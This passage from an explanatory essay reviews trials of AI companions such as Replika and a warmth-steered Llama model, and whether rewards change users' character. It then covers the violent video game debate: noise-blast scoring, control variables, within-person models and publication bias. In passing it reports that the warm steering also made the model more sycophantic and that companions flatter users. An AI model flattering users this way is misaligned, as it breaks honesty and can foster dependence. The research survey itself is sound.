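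Only the tit for tat and "bungo" studies clearly made rewards depend on conduct, and the extra cooperation that followed tit for tat lasted less than half of the next game. No experiment has tested whether a meter like Ani's changes how users treat other people.

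## Whether any change lasts

The habit view and the view that people keep AI and human company apart also differ on what happens after the rewards stop. If rewarded conduct becomes a habit, a user whom Ani's meter has made more patient should stay more patient after xAI removes the meter, but if the user was only responding to the points, the patience should fade. On the third view, users who give up the companion would probably soon spend as much time with other people as they did before, but their raised expectations might take longer to fall.

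A change can last for years and still disappear once its cause is gone. Someone might be kinder to their sister for as long as they chat with Ani every evening, because the chats put them in a good mood, and return to normal a week after deleting the app. To tell this apart from a durable change, researchers have to measure people before they start, when they stop, and again some time later. Simone Kühn and colleagues did this in a trial of a violent video game, but most trials of companions end on the last day of use. Researchers can learn from such a trial whether an effect builds up or wears off during use, but they can't distinguish a changed character from a mood that Ani renews every night.

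Rewards can also stop while use continues, for example if a company removes the meter but keeps the character. None of the trials below tested this. The deactivation experiment followed people for two weeks afterwards, but it tested a break from AI rather than the end of a reward.

### Three weeks with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof. The 155 who finished did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

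The two groups did not differ reliably in loneliness, in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships, or in social health, a scale that covers satisfaction with friends, family and community. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two. By day 21 there was no reliable difference, although people were still chatting every day, so a two-week trial would have missed this change.

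With about 78 people in each group, chance can easily move d by 0.3 in either direction. The trial could therefore have missed an effect of 0.2, which is about what Ibrahim and colleagues found for satisfaction with social life. It also provides little evidence about the effect of rewards, because Replika and the word games both had game-like screens and gave non-monetary rewards for taking part. The comparison therefore measures what a companion adds to a pastime that already rewards people.

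The trial could not have detected a change in personality, since participants filled in the personality questionnaire only on day 1. Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey, which asked about social health again. Those answers could have shown a lasting or delayed effect, but Guingrich and Graziano report only whether people had continued their assigned task. After three weeks of daily use during the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users had continued (22%), compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players (62%), and only six were still using Replika when surveyed. But the researchers had chosen Replika for them, and people who seek out a companion may be much more likely to keep using it.

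### Users who saw Replika as more human

Guingrich and Graziano put more emphasis on a different result. People who wanted company more on day 1 tended to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger impact on their social lives (0.52). Using mediation analysis, the researchers estimated that seeing Replika as humanlike accounted for 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting a larger impact.

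This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because participants were randomly assigned to use Replika but not to find it humanlike. Those who saw it as more humanlike mostly said that it had helped, but they were also more positive about AI in general, so they might have credited it with improving their social lives even if it hadn't.

The "impact" was also only participants' opinion of how helpful or harmful the chatbot had been. Scores on the social health scale, which didn't ask them to judge the chatbot, were unrelated to how humanlike they found it. Among people who had played word games, those who attributed more of a mind to the games also reported that the games had affected their relationships more, though this correlation was weaker (0.33). Word games are unlikely to affect relationships by seeming conscious, so some of the correlation probably reflects how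 people answer questionnaires.

### Why heavy users can end up lonelier

Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation reliably affected how much people socialised. But those who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores.

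The researchers did not control how long people chatted. The average was about five minutes a day, but the lightest user averaged one minute and the heaviest almost 28. Because people chose how much to chat, their circumstances may have affected both their use of the chatbot and how they fared.

Suppose 100 people start the month equally lonely, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. In the second week, 20 of them go through a break-up. They become lonelier, and because they want to talk about it, they start chatting for fifteen minutes a day instead of five. At the end of the month, the heavy users are lonelier than the light users. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't remove the difference, because the break-ups came later. The data would look the same if nobody had broken up and the extra ten minutes a day had made the heavy users lonelier.

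The March 2025 version of the study reports small differences between the assigned groups on other outcomes. For example, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. But these comparisons adjust for time spent chatting, and the voices led people to chat for longer (about 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, against 4.4 with text). At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares a typical user of the expressive voice with a text user who is keener than most. If keen users tend to be lonelier anyway, this will make the voice look beneficial even if it has no effect on loneliness.

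Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all the groups over the four weeks. Everyone used ChatGPT, so there was no group without it for comparison, and the cause could have been the chatbot, the season or a run of holidays. The last survey came at the end of that period, so any effect might have disappeared a week later.

### Warmth on a dial

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard an AI tried to form a relationship with its user. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Adding the vector to Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, made it warm, chatty and inclined to claim feelings, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers could adjust the strength by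 degrees, and in their tests the setting held even when a user asked the model to behave differently.

Researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI set to one of five levels of warmth, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later, with no more conversations in between. The table gives the difference between people who used a warm version and those who used a cold one.

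| Outcome | At the end of four weeks of chats | About a month after one session |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0 to 100) | +5.8 | no reliable difference |
| Belief that AI is conscious (0 to 100) | +4.9 | no reliable difference |
| Social health (loneliness, contact with others) | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Emotional health (mood, anxiety, well-being) | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

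The two columns differ in delay as well as in the number of sessions, so they don't show that one session leaves no trace while a month of sessions changes people for good. People in the four-week trial answered on the day of their last conversation, and the researchers didn't follow up with them a month later. Their interest in AI companionship may have faded by then as completely as it seems to have faded after a single session, if a single session had any effect at all.

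This trial was much larger than the Replika trial, so its result for social health is more informative. The estimated difference was 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10, so using a warm AI instead of a cold one for four weeks had at most a very small average effect on loneliness and social contact. The questions did not cover how participants treated the people they saw, so someone could have become short-tempered with their sister and still scored the same.

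The AI's warmth, like most of Ani's affection, did not depend on what people did, so it could only reward them for coming back. It did seem to make them want to come back. At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, yet users of the warm versions were sadder than users of the cold ones when each week's conversations ended. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern.

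That gives some support to the habit view, since researchers usually test for a habit by checking whether people continue after the reward has lost its value. However, Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by how sad people felt when the chats ended, not by whether they went on chatting, and the attachment was to the AI. The steering also made the model more sycophantic, so the effects of warmth can't be separated from those of agreement in this trial.

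### A year of Reddit posts

Few studies follow people for longer than a couple of months. Yunhao Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared people's Reddit posts from the year before they first mentioned Replika with their posts from the year after. They also matched these people with similar Reddit users and compared how the two groups' posts changed. After the first mention, Replika users expressed more emotion and grief and wrote more about their relations with other people, but they also wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

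A year is long enough for a change in disposition to appear. But people who mention Replika may have already used it for months, or may go on using it for months, so the study can't separate changes during use from changes that outlast it. Matching also can't account for events that users hadn't yet posted about, such as a bereavement, which could lead someone both to try Replika and to write about grief and loneliness. Reddit posts also may not reflect how people behave elsewhere, such as how patient they are with a sister on the phone.

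Users who leave one companion may move to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 companion users chat weekly with a plain chatbot the researchers had set up. By the third week, participants' views of it had moved significantly closer to those they held of their own companions. If someone deletes Ani and soon feels much the same about a replacement that also flatters them, a survey six months later will not show what happens when the rewards stop. Researchers would need to ask what people had used since.

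### A coaching app that people chose

The best evidence that software can shift a trait comes from people who wanted to change. In *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) tested PEACH, a smartphone app that coached people for three months. Each of the 1,523 participants chose one of five broad traits, such as extraversion or conscientiousness, to raise or lower. A chatbot then gave them information, tasks to try in daily life, feedback and encouragement.

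People who received the coaching reported more change than a control group who waited a month for it. Those who wanted more of a trait reported an increase (d = 0.52), and those who wanted less of one reported a decrease (d = −0.58). Friends, relatives and partners also noticed the increases (d = 0.35), but the decreases they reported were not statistically significant (d = −0.22). Both sets of changes were still present three months after the coaching ended.

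These are large effects for an app, and ratings by other people are better evidence than most companion studies have. But the control group waited only one month, so the randomised comparison covers only the first third of the coaching. After that, Stieger and colleagues could compare participants only with their own earlier ratings. People often sign up for coaching when they feel at their worst, and many would rate themselves somewhat better three months later without it.

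Most participants also dropped out. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (Olaru, Stieger and colleagues, 2022), a reanalysis of the data, reports that only about 36% completed the survey at the end of the coaching. A year later, 157 of the original 1,523 answered another survey. Their gains in extraversion and conscientiousness had held, and those who wanted to be less neurotic had improved further. But these 157 were more agreeable and conscientious than the people who had dropped out. The results are roughly what we would expect if coaching worked only for people who persisted with it.

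Olaru and colleagues also examined which parts of each trait had changed. The table shows some of the changes as Cohen's d, measured from the start of the coaching.

| Goal | Part of the trait | Own rating at the end | Own rating three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More extraverted | Sociability | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| More extraverted | Assertiveness | not reliable | not reliable |
| More conscientious | Productiveness | 0.64 | 0.93 |
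| More conscientious | Responsibility | not reliable | not reliable |
| Less negative emotion | Anxiety | −0.57 | −0.89 |

People who wanted to be more extraverted saw themselves as much more sociable afterwards but no more assertive, and those who wanted to be more conscientious felt more productive but no more responsible. The coaching seems to have changed some tendencies within each trait, but not the whole trait. This could still count as a change of disposition, since sociability shows in many situations, but it is narrower than the main result suggests.

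Friends and relatives mostly noticed less change than the participants did. They reported no reliable change in sociability, productiveness or anxiety. The only reliable change they reported was in assertiveness, three months after the coaching (d = 0.40), and participants had noticed little change in that part of extraversion themselves. Splitting people by goal left small groups, so real changes could have gone undetected. But a close friend should fairly easily notice if someone has become a whole standard deviation more sociable, so some of the change was probably in how participants saw themselves.

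### AI coaches in 2025 and 2026

PEACH predates today's language models, and trials of newer AI coaches have mostly been short. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) had 400 people talk with an AI once. For half of them, the AI explained intellectual humility, asked them to apply it to examples, and then questioned their reasoning as they came up with situations of their own. The other half had an unrelated conversation of the same length.

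The first group's ratings of their own humility rose 0.19 points more than the second group's on a seven-point scale (an effect of 0.46, on a measure much like Cohen's d). Two weeks later, the effect was 0.41. About 14.5% of the first group improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 4.5% of the second.

This study is unusually good evidence of persistence because the control group stayed in it for the full two weeks. But the researchers measured humility only by asking people about themselves. Someone who has just learned in a conversation that humble people welcome opposing views knows which answer is admirable, and may remember it two weeks later without behaving any differently when people disagree with them.

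A single conversation can also change how people describe themselves, even when it involves no teaching. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, found that after people talked with GPT-4o once about personal topics, their descriptions of their own personality moved closer to the AI's. The shift was larger after longer conversations, but the researchers measured it immediately afterwards, so it may have lasted only minutes. Character is unlikely to change that quickly, which is a reason to distrust any trial that relies on self-description alone.

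In Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, employed adults set three career goals after talking with an AI coach, after answering written questions on the same topics, or with no help. Two weeks later, those who had used the AI coach reported more progress than those who had no help (d = 0.33). They did not report reliably more progress than those who had answered the written questions (d = 0.08), although the AI had made them feel more accountable. Reflecting on their goals may have helped people as much as the coach did. The analysis covers 323 of the 517 people who started.

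*Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* reports a large gain in conscientiousness after twelve weeks (d = 0.93), but only 44 people finished the trial, and the result is harder to attribute to software because the coaching group also had sessions with human coaches. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* describes mixed findings on health, with somewhat more consistent short-term benefits for health behaviour.

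### Why asking to change matters

PEACH shows that using an app for a few months can probably change some of people's personality traits, at least by their own account. This counts against the claim that adult personality is too stable for software to affect. But it is weak evidence that Ani could do the same, because PEACH's users, unlike Ani's, had asked to change.

People who choose a goal have a reason to work on it outside the app. PEACH gave its users tasks for daily life, so someone who wanted to be more sociable might talk to a colleague at lunch. The new behaviour didn't have to carry over from the app to dealings with people, because users were already practising it there. Ani's meter counted only what users said to Ani, so a user could reach the top stage without speaking kindly to anyone else.

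People who asked PEACH to make them more conscientious initially rated themselves 1.19 standard deviations lower on that trait than the other participants did, so they had more room to improve and more reason to be pleased with any sign of progress. An app that rewards everyone for patience will have many users who are already patient and have less room to improve.

Wanting to change may not be essential. Mahjabin and Baten's participants had not asked to become humbler, but their humility ratings rose. However, the AI had explained the trait and why it was worth having, so they could decide to adopt it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, three weeks of unexplained agreement had no detectable effect on humility. The two trials used different methods, but they suggest that teaching people a trait openly may affect them more than quietly rewarding them does.

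A chosen goal can also outlast the app. Someone who wanted to be more patient still wants to be after the coaching ends, and may keep practising. A user who was patient with Ani to earn an outfit loses that reason once they have it. On the other hand, people can decide to give up a goal they chose, but they can't decide to resist an influence they never noticed, such as an app rewarding their contempt for an ex-partner.

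## What the video game studies measured

Like Ani's meter, video games reward particular behaviour, and many popular games reward shooting people. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether these games make players more aggressive outside the game, and much of the argument is about how to measure aggression and play.

*Influence of Media Violence on Youth* (2003), a review covering television, films, games and music, makes the strongest version of the claim, reporting "unequivocal evidence" that violent media make aggressive and violent behaviour more likely, immediately and in the long term. A decade later, Malte Elson and Christopher Ferguson, in *Twenty-Five Years of Research on Violence in Digital Games and Aggression*, called the evidence on games "at best, mixed".

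The theory behind the claim is the General Aggression Model, which the psychologists Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman developed. *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?* (Lacko, Machackova and Smahel, 2024) describes its two parts. In the short term, a person's traits and situation affect their mood, thoughts and arousal. The person then judges what is happening and responds, either on impulse or after thinking. For example, someone who has just played a shooting game may be quicker to take being jostled in a queue as an insult. In the long term, repeated exposure changes personality, making people more aggressive and less sensitive to violence.

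The dispute reached the US Supreme Court in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association. In 2011 the Court struck down, by seven votes to two, a California law that banned the sale of violent games to minors. Because the law restricted speech, California needed strong proof of harm, and the majority thought the studies showed a correlation at best. The majority was scathing about one study in which children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The Court did not decide whether games make anyone aggressive.

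### Noise blasts and hot sauce

The most widely used laboratory test of aggression is the competitive reaction time task, in which people blast an opponent with noise. Borchert (2013), in *Competitive Reaction Time Task*, a software manual, traces it to a 1967 task by the psychologist Stuart Taylor, who used electric shocks. A typical session in a video game study goes like this:

1. The participant plays either a violent or a non-violent game, often for about a quarter of an hour.
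2. The researcher says that the participant will now compete with someone in another room to press a button faster.
3. Before each round, the participant sets the loudness and length of the noise that the opponent will hear if the opponent loses.
4. Whoever loses the round hears the noise that the other chose.
5. After about 25 rounds, the researcher turns the participant's settings into an aggression score.

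The opponent doesn't exist. A computer program sets who wins each round and how loud a blast the participant hears, so that everyone gets the same provocation.

In the hot sauce task, participants learn that a stranger dislikes spicy food but will have to eat whatever they pour, and the researcher weighs the sauce. In *The Effect of Online Violent Video Games on Levels of Aggression*, people who had played Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 poured an average of 16.1 grams of chilli sauce, compared with 9.1 grams for people who had played LittleBigPlanet 2 (d of about 0.58). Whether people had played online made no reliable difference.

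The amounts varied twice as much after the violent game (a standard deviation of 15.3 grams, against 7.7), so a few people who poured very large amounts may account for much of the gap. The two games also differ in more than violence. Call of Duty is a fast military shooter and LittleBigPlanet is a cheerful puzzle game about rag dolls, so an effect of pace or frustration could be mistaken for an effect of violence.

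Joseph Hilgard and colleagues varied a game's violence and its difficulty separately. They found no evidence that either made people more aggressive, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Study Finds No Evidence That More Violent, Difficult Video Games Spur Aggression*. But some participants had worked out what the study was about, which can affect the result. In *The Game Within the Game*, habitual players of violent games behaved less aggressively when researchers presented the hypothesis that such games have an effect than when they presented the hypothesis of no effect. Players who guess an experiment's purpose may be behaving less aggressively to defend their hobby, which could hide a real effect.

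### One record, five scores

Even when a noise-blast session goes perfectly, the researcher still has to decide what to count. Suppose one person has just played a violent game and another a neutral one, and that they choose these settings over five rounds. (The numbers are invented.)

| Round | After the violent game | After the neutral game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | loudness 7, 1 second | loudness 4, 2 seconds |
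| 2 | loudness 3, 1 second | loudness 6, 2 seconds |
| 3 | loudness 3, 1 second | loudness 7, 3 seconds |
| 4 | loudness 9, 2 seconds | loudness 6, 2 seconds |
| 5 | loudness 8, 1 second | loudness 7, 3 seconds |

Which of them was more aggressive depends on the score.

| Score | Violent game | Neutral game | More aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness in round 1 | 7 | 4 | Violent game |
| Number of blasts at 8 or above | 2 | 0 | Violent game |
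| Average loudness | 6.0 | 6.0 | Neither |
| Average length in seconds | 1.2 | 2.4 | Neutral game |
| Average of loudness × length | 7.8 | 14.8 | Neutral game |

Each score has a decent argument for it. The first round shows how people behave before the opponent has provoked them. Very loud blasts are the clearest sign of wanting to hurt the opponent. Averages use all the data, and scores that include duration reflect that a long noise is worse than a short one. A researcher who believes that violent games are harmful could sincerely find the first two arguments most convincing, especially after seeing the results.

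*Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) cites a catalogue by Elson that lists more than 155 ways of scoring the task in about 125 papers, some of which use several. *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* (Elson, Mohseni and colleagues, 2014) applied published scoring methods to the data from three studies and found large differences in both effect size and statistical significance, depending on the method.

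Defenders of the task see its flexibility as useful. *The competitive reaction time task* (2019) argues that it lets researchers test many hypotheses, and someone studying unprovoked aggression does need a different score from someone studying revenge. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) also found that the task's links with personality traits varied only slightly from one score to another. This finding conflicts with Elson's result less than it seems to, because a slight change in the score can determine whether a small effect is statistically significant. Someone who reads only a study's paper can't tell how many scores the researchers tried.

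The flexibility would do little harm if researchers chose a score before seeing the data, or all used the same one. In *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*, Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues offer a free version of the task and a data-derived scoring method for this purpose.

### From noise blasts to violence

Researchers generally define aggression as action intended to harm someone. A participant who sets the noise to 8 may want to harm a rival, put them off, or make a dull task more interesting. The researcher has given permission, the rival has supposedly agreed to take part and can retaliate, and nobody gets hurt. A fight outside a pub has none of these features. Pouring chilli sauce for a stranger is arguably more like a practical joke than a fight.

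Defenders of these experiments usually reply that they were never meant to reproduce assault. Researchers can't ethically let people hit each other, and random assignment lets them test causes in a way that a survey of real fights does not. One defender, quoted by TechSpot, says most aggression in people's lives is things like saying something unkind to a friend or girlfriend when angry: "That is true aggression, and it does hurt, right?" *Influence of Media Violence on Youth* reports larger effects on mild than on severe aggression.

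This is a reasonable defence of studying mild aggression, but it also narrows the claim. At most, a loud blast shows that someone is more willing to be unpleasant a few minutes after playing. Researchers need other evidence to conclude that games cause serious violence or change what a player is like a year later. That evidence comes mostly from surveys of how people play and behave in ordinary life.

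### How much violence someone plays

Survey researchers also have to measure exposure, meaning how much each person has played violent games, and most rely on asking participants. But people misjudge their hours, and aggressive teenagers may notice more violence in a game than gentle ones do. Przybylski and Weinstein also warn about mischievous responding, in which young people give extreme answers for fun. If the same young people falsely claim to play all day and to fight every week, the two answers will correlate even if games have no effect.

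Researchers can also combine the answers in different ways. Przybylski and Weinstein describe three papers that used data from one project in Singapore. The first built a single score from how often players shoot or kill each other, how often characters try to hurt each other's feelings and, counted in reverse, how often players help each other. The second used four questions, two of them new, and made separate violent and non-violent scores. The third again used a single score, based on four questions that it did not identify.

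Official ratings don't depend on the player's opinion of how violent a game is. PEGI, the European system, puts a badge on games that depict violence, and researchers can look up each game that a teenager names. Rating systems agree fairly well with each other. But the badge is crude, since mild fantasy fighting gets the same one as Grand Theft Auto. Teenagers also still have to report which games they play and for how long.

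For *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect*, Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues (2022) obtained the start and end times of every session from the publishers of Apex Legends and Outriders. They matched these logs with three surveys over six weeks, in which 2,580 players rated how often they had felt angry in the past fortnight, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then tested whether players felt angrier after a fortnight of playing more than usual. An extra hour a day made almost no difference. For Apex Legends players, the average estimate was a decrease in anger of about 0.01 points.

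These records measure play much better than any questionnaire does, but the study's measure of aggression was much weaker. It measured feelings of anger, and anger and harmful behaviour can each occur without the other. There is also some uncertainty that the average doesn't show. The margin of error for Apex Legends allowed for a half-point rise in anger from only 1.6 extra hours of play a day.

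The sample was also unusual. Only 0.18% of invited Apex Legends players and 2.78% of invited Outriders players agreed to take part, and fewer than a quarter of the sample remained at the third survey. Johannes and colleagues acknowledge that people who find these games relaxing may be more likely to volunteer. The typical participant was 33 and had played video games for 25 years, so any change that shooting games made to these people's characters had probably happened long before the logs began.

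### British teenagers and control variables

Przybylski and Weinstein tried to avoid most of these problems in a survey of 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds. A journal accepted their plan before they collected the data. Teenagers named the three games they had played most in the past month and how long they had played each, and a coder who didn't know the purpose of the study looked up each game's PEGI badges. A parent or other carer, not the teenager, reported on aggressive behaviour, using five items such as "Often fights with other children or bullies them".

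The researchers found no reliable link between time in violent games and aggression (r = 0.01, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.10). The correlation was well below the benchmark of 0.21 they had taken from earlier studies. They also found no link when they graded violence from 0 to 3 using age ratings, or when they used North American ratings instead.

*The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalysed the same data and did find a link. It coded the violence in each game in more detail, criticised the carers' questionnaire, and removed what it called overcontrol. The paper seems to have begun as Miles-Novelo's doctoral dissertation, *Media effects research* (2022).

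Overcontrol means adjusting for something that is part of the effect under study. Before testing the link with games, Przybylski and Weinstein adjusted for gender and for the teenagers' own ratings of their physical aggression, verbal aggression, anger and hostility. In effect, they compared players with non-players who rated themselves equally aggressive. Suppose violent games make teenagers more hot-tempered, and hot-tempered teenagers fight more. Players would then fight no more than non-players with equally hot tempers, even though the games had caused some of the fights.

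But the adjustment may also be necessary. If violent games have no effect but hot-tempered teenagers prefer them, players will still get into more fights, and without the adjustment researchers will wrongly blame the games. A single survey can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show whether the temper or the gaming came first.

The published correlations give some idea of how much the adjustment matters.

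| Measure of play | Adjusted for | Correlation with carers' reports of aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Time in violent games | nothing | 0.08 |
| Time in violent games | gender (approximate) | 0.07 |
| Time in violent games | gender and the four ratings | 0.01 |
| Plays any violent game | nothing | −0.15 |
| Agrees that they spend a lot of time on video games | nothing | 0.25 |

Without control variables, the link with time spent in violent games was small but statistically significant, so the choice of controls largely determined whether the original measure showed a link. But dropping every control closes only about a third of the gap between 0.01 and the benchmark of 0.21. Closing the rest with these data would require measuring play or aggression differently.

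The last two rows show how much the measure of play can matter. Carers rated teenagers who played at least one violent game as slightly less aggressive than the others, but they rated teenagers who felt they played a lot, whatever the game, as more aggressive. Przybylski and Weinstein point out that they could have based a paper on the 0.25 if they had not fixed a plan in advance.

Their critics have a good case against the badge, which doesn't distinguish a little violence from a lot. They also have a point about the carers' questionnaire, which covers lying and stealing as well as fighting. But carers' reports correlated at 0.62 with how physically aggressive the teenagers said they were, so the questionnaire did measure a good deal of aggression. The reanalysts chose their measures after the original result was public, so their finding needs confirmation in data that nobody has analysed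 yet.

### Czech teenagers, between and within

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether changes in their play come before changes in their behaviour. Lacko and colleagues surveyed 3,010 Czech adolescents, aged 11 to 16 at the start, up to four times, six months apart. Participants named up to three games they played most and rated their own physical and verbal aggression. The researchers scored each game's violence from 0 to 5, mostly using ratings by Common Sense Media.

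Suppose Adam usually plays very violent games and is fairly aggressive, while Ben plays gentle ones and is placid. Comparing the boys gives a positive link between game violence and aggression, which researchers call a between-person association. It could exist because violent games made Adam aggressive, because aggressive boys like such games, or because Adam has an older brother who fights with him and lends him games. If Adam switches to football games for six months and becomes calmer than usual, then becomes more aggressive again when he returns to shooters, that is a within-person effect. This compares Adam with himself, so whatever stays the same about his family and temperament can't explain the change.

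Lacko and colleagues used a model that separates the two. In simplified form, its within-person part is

a₂ = c·a₁ + b·g₁ + error

Here a₁ and a₂ are how far someone's aggression is above or below their own usual level at one survey and the next, and g₁ is the same for game violence at the earlier survey. c measures how strongly unusual aggression persists from one survey to the next, and b is the within-person effect of games.

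People whose games were more violent tended to be more aggressive, both physically (r = 0.24) and verbally (r = 0.12). The table gives the standardised estimates of b, with margins of error.

| Interval | Physical aggression | Verbal aggression |
|---|---|---|
| First to second survey | −0.02 (−0.10 to 0.06) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.08) |
| Second to third | −0.08 (−0.17 to 0.01) | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.07) |
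| Third to fourth | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.16) | −0.07 (−0.16 to 0.02) |

None of these six estimates is statistically significant, and five are zero or slightly negative. Lacko and colleagues concluded that aggressive adolescents may prefer violent games, but the games had not made them more aggressive. Their evidence for that preference was inconsistent, since a rise in physical aggression preceded more violent play in one interval and less in another.

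The estimates are less precise than the conclusion suggests. Under the guidelines the researchers used, 0.07 is a medium effect of this kind and 0.12 is a large one, and the margin of error for physical aggression in the last interval includes both. Only 1,052 participants answered the fourth survey. The exposure score also ignored playing time, because it recorded only the violence level of the most violent game a participant named. A boy who went from playing Grand Theft Auto for an hour a week to four hours a night would keep the same score, so the test depends on people who switched games.

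Teng and Bushman (2026), in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects*, raise six objections, including missing data, doubtful measures and a model with too many parameters. The objection about parameters concerns whether to let the effect vary over time. Lacko and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each interval, whereas Johannes and colleagues assumed that the effect was the same each time, which gives a more precise estimate if the assumption is right. Lacko and colleagues had also tried holding the effect equal across intervals, and that version fitted the data worse. But it held several other quantities equal too, so the worse fit doesn't show that the effect of games varied.

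Teng and Bushman reanalysed the data with two models of their own. They found a strong positive association between violent game play and aggression when they compared different adolescents, but a negative one when they compared each adolescent with themselves over time. Neither team's main results therefore show a harmful within-person effect on aggression. Teng and Bushman did find a harmful within-person effect on cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what others feel, which fell after adolescents played violent games more than usual.

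Lacko, Macháčková and Šmahel (2026) replied in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, rerunning the analysis in many different ways. Some results were inconsistent, and overall they did not consistently support the General Aggression Model. The first preprint, *Analytical Robustness or Theoretical Preservation?*, was sharper and dismissed many criticisms as unsupported or as matters of preference. Both versions argue that the model risks becoming impossible to refute if its supporters can count contradictory findings in its favour.

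Some other studies fit the model better. Lacko and colleagues cite two earlier studies by Teng and others that surveyed players three times and found that violent play predicted aggression or bullying within the same person. Both relied on players' own judgements of how violent their games were. But a study that questioned people up to 27 times found an effect of almost zero in one sample and no reliable effect in another.

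The model's supporters also have a reason not to rely on within-person tests alone. If years of violent games had made Adam aggressive by the age of 11, when the surveys began, a within-person analysis would count that aggression as part of his usual level, a stable difference between him and Ben. It could detect only the effects games had on him after that. To detect the earlier effects, researchers would have to start before children play their first violent game.

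## How large the video game effect is, and how publication bias distorts it

A single study of violent games may or may not find an effect, so both sides of the debate rely on meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. The average correlation in the best-known meta-analyses fell from about 0.2 in 2010 to about 0.06 in 2020, partly because researchers pooled different kinds of studies. They also disagreed about how many weak or null results went unpublished and how small an effect must be before it stops mattering.

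### The first two averages

*Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010), by Craig Anderson and colleagues, pooled several kinds of study, including surveys that followed people over time. It covered aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, as well as arousal, empathy and helpfulness. *Violent video games* (2010), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, gives the correlation as 0.19 across all the studies and 0.24 across the most rigorous ones. At those values, violent games statistically explain between 3.6% and 5.8% of the variation in aggressiveness. The higher correlation in the rigorous studies helped the case against games, because better methods should have weakened the link if poor methods had created it.

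Ferguson and Kilburn disputed this the same year in *Much Ado About Nothing*. They pointed out that earlier meta-analyses had found little effect when they used the measures closest to serious aggression.

Ferguson then pooled 101 studies of children and adolescents in *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* (2015), because most earlier research had used college students. The correlation between video games and aggression was 0.06. The correlations with depressive symptoms, attention problems and less helpful behaviour were between 0.03 and 0.04, and the correlation with school performance was −0.01. Other researchers later reanalysed this work with a different statistical model and got 0.055 for violent games. Ferguson preferred figures adjusted for other influences, such as gender and family, which are usually lower than unadjusted ones. As with the British teenagers, critics can object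 that some of these adjustments remove part of the effect.

### When only significant results reach print

Publication bias arises when studies with positive results are more likely to appear in journals than studies without them. Suppose violent games make people more aggressive, but only by a d of 0.10. A hundred teams each test this with 50 people who play a violent game and 50 who play a neutral one. Each team's result has a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of about √(2/50) = 0.2, so most results will fall between −0.3 and 0.5. A result has to exceed about 0.39 to count as statistically significant evidence of harm, and about seven of the hundred teams will get a result that large.

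If journals publish those seven and reject the rest, the published average is

0.10 + 0.2 × φ(1.46) / (1 − Φ(1.46)) ≈ 0.48

Here 1.46 is the gap between the true effect and the threshold, in standard errors. φ is the height of the bell curve at that point, and 1 − Φ is the share of the curve beyond it. The effect reported in the journals is almost five times the true effect, even though every team ran a fair test and invented no data.

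A true correlation of 0.05 would appear as 0.23 in the published studies. That is very close to the 0.24 from the most rigorous studies in 2010, though the match doesn't prove that the 0.24 arose this way. Real journals are also less strict than this calculation assumes. If they published one in five of the other results as well, the average would be about 0.19, which is still nearly four times the true value.

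Significant results from larger studies overstate the effect less. With 500 people in each group, about 35 of the hundred teams would get a significant result, and those results would average about 0.17. Several methods for correcting publication bias rely on this difference between small and large studies.

### Three corrections

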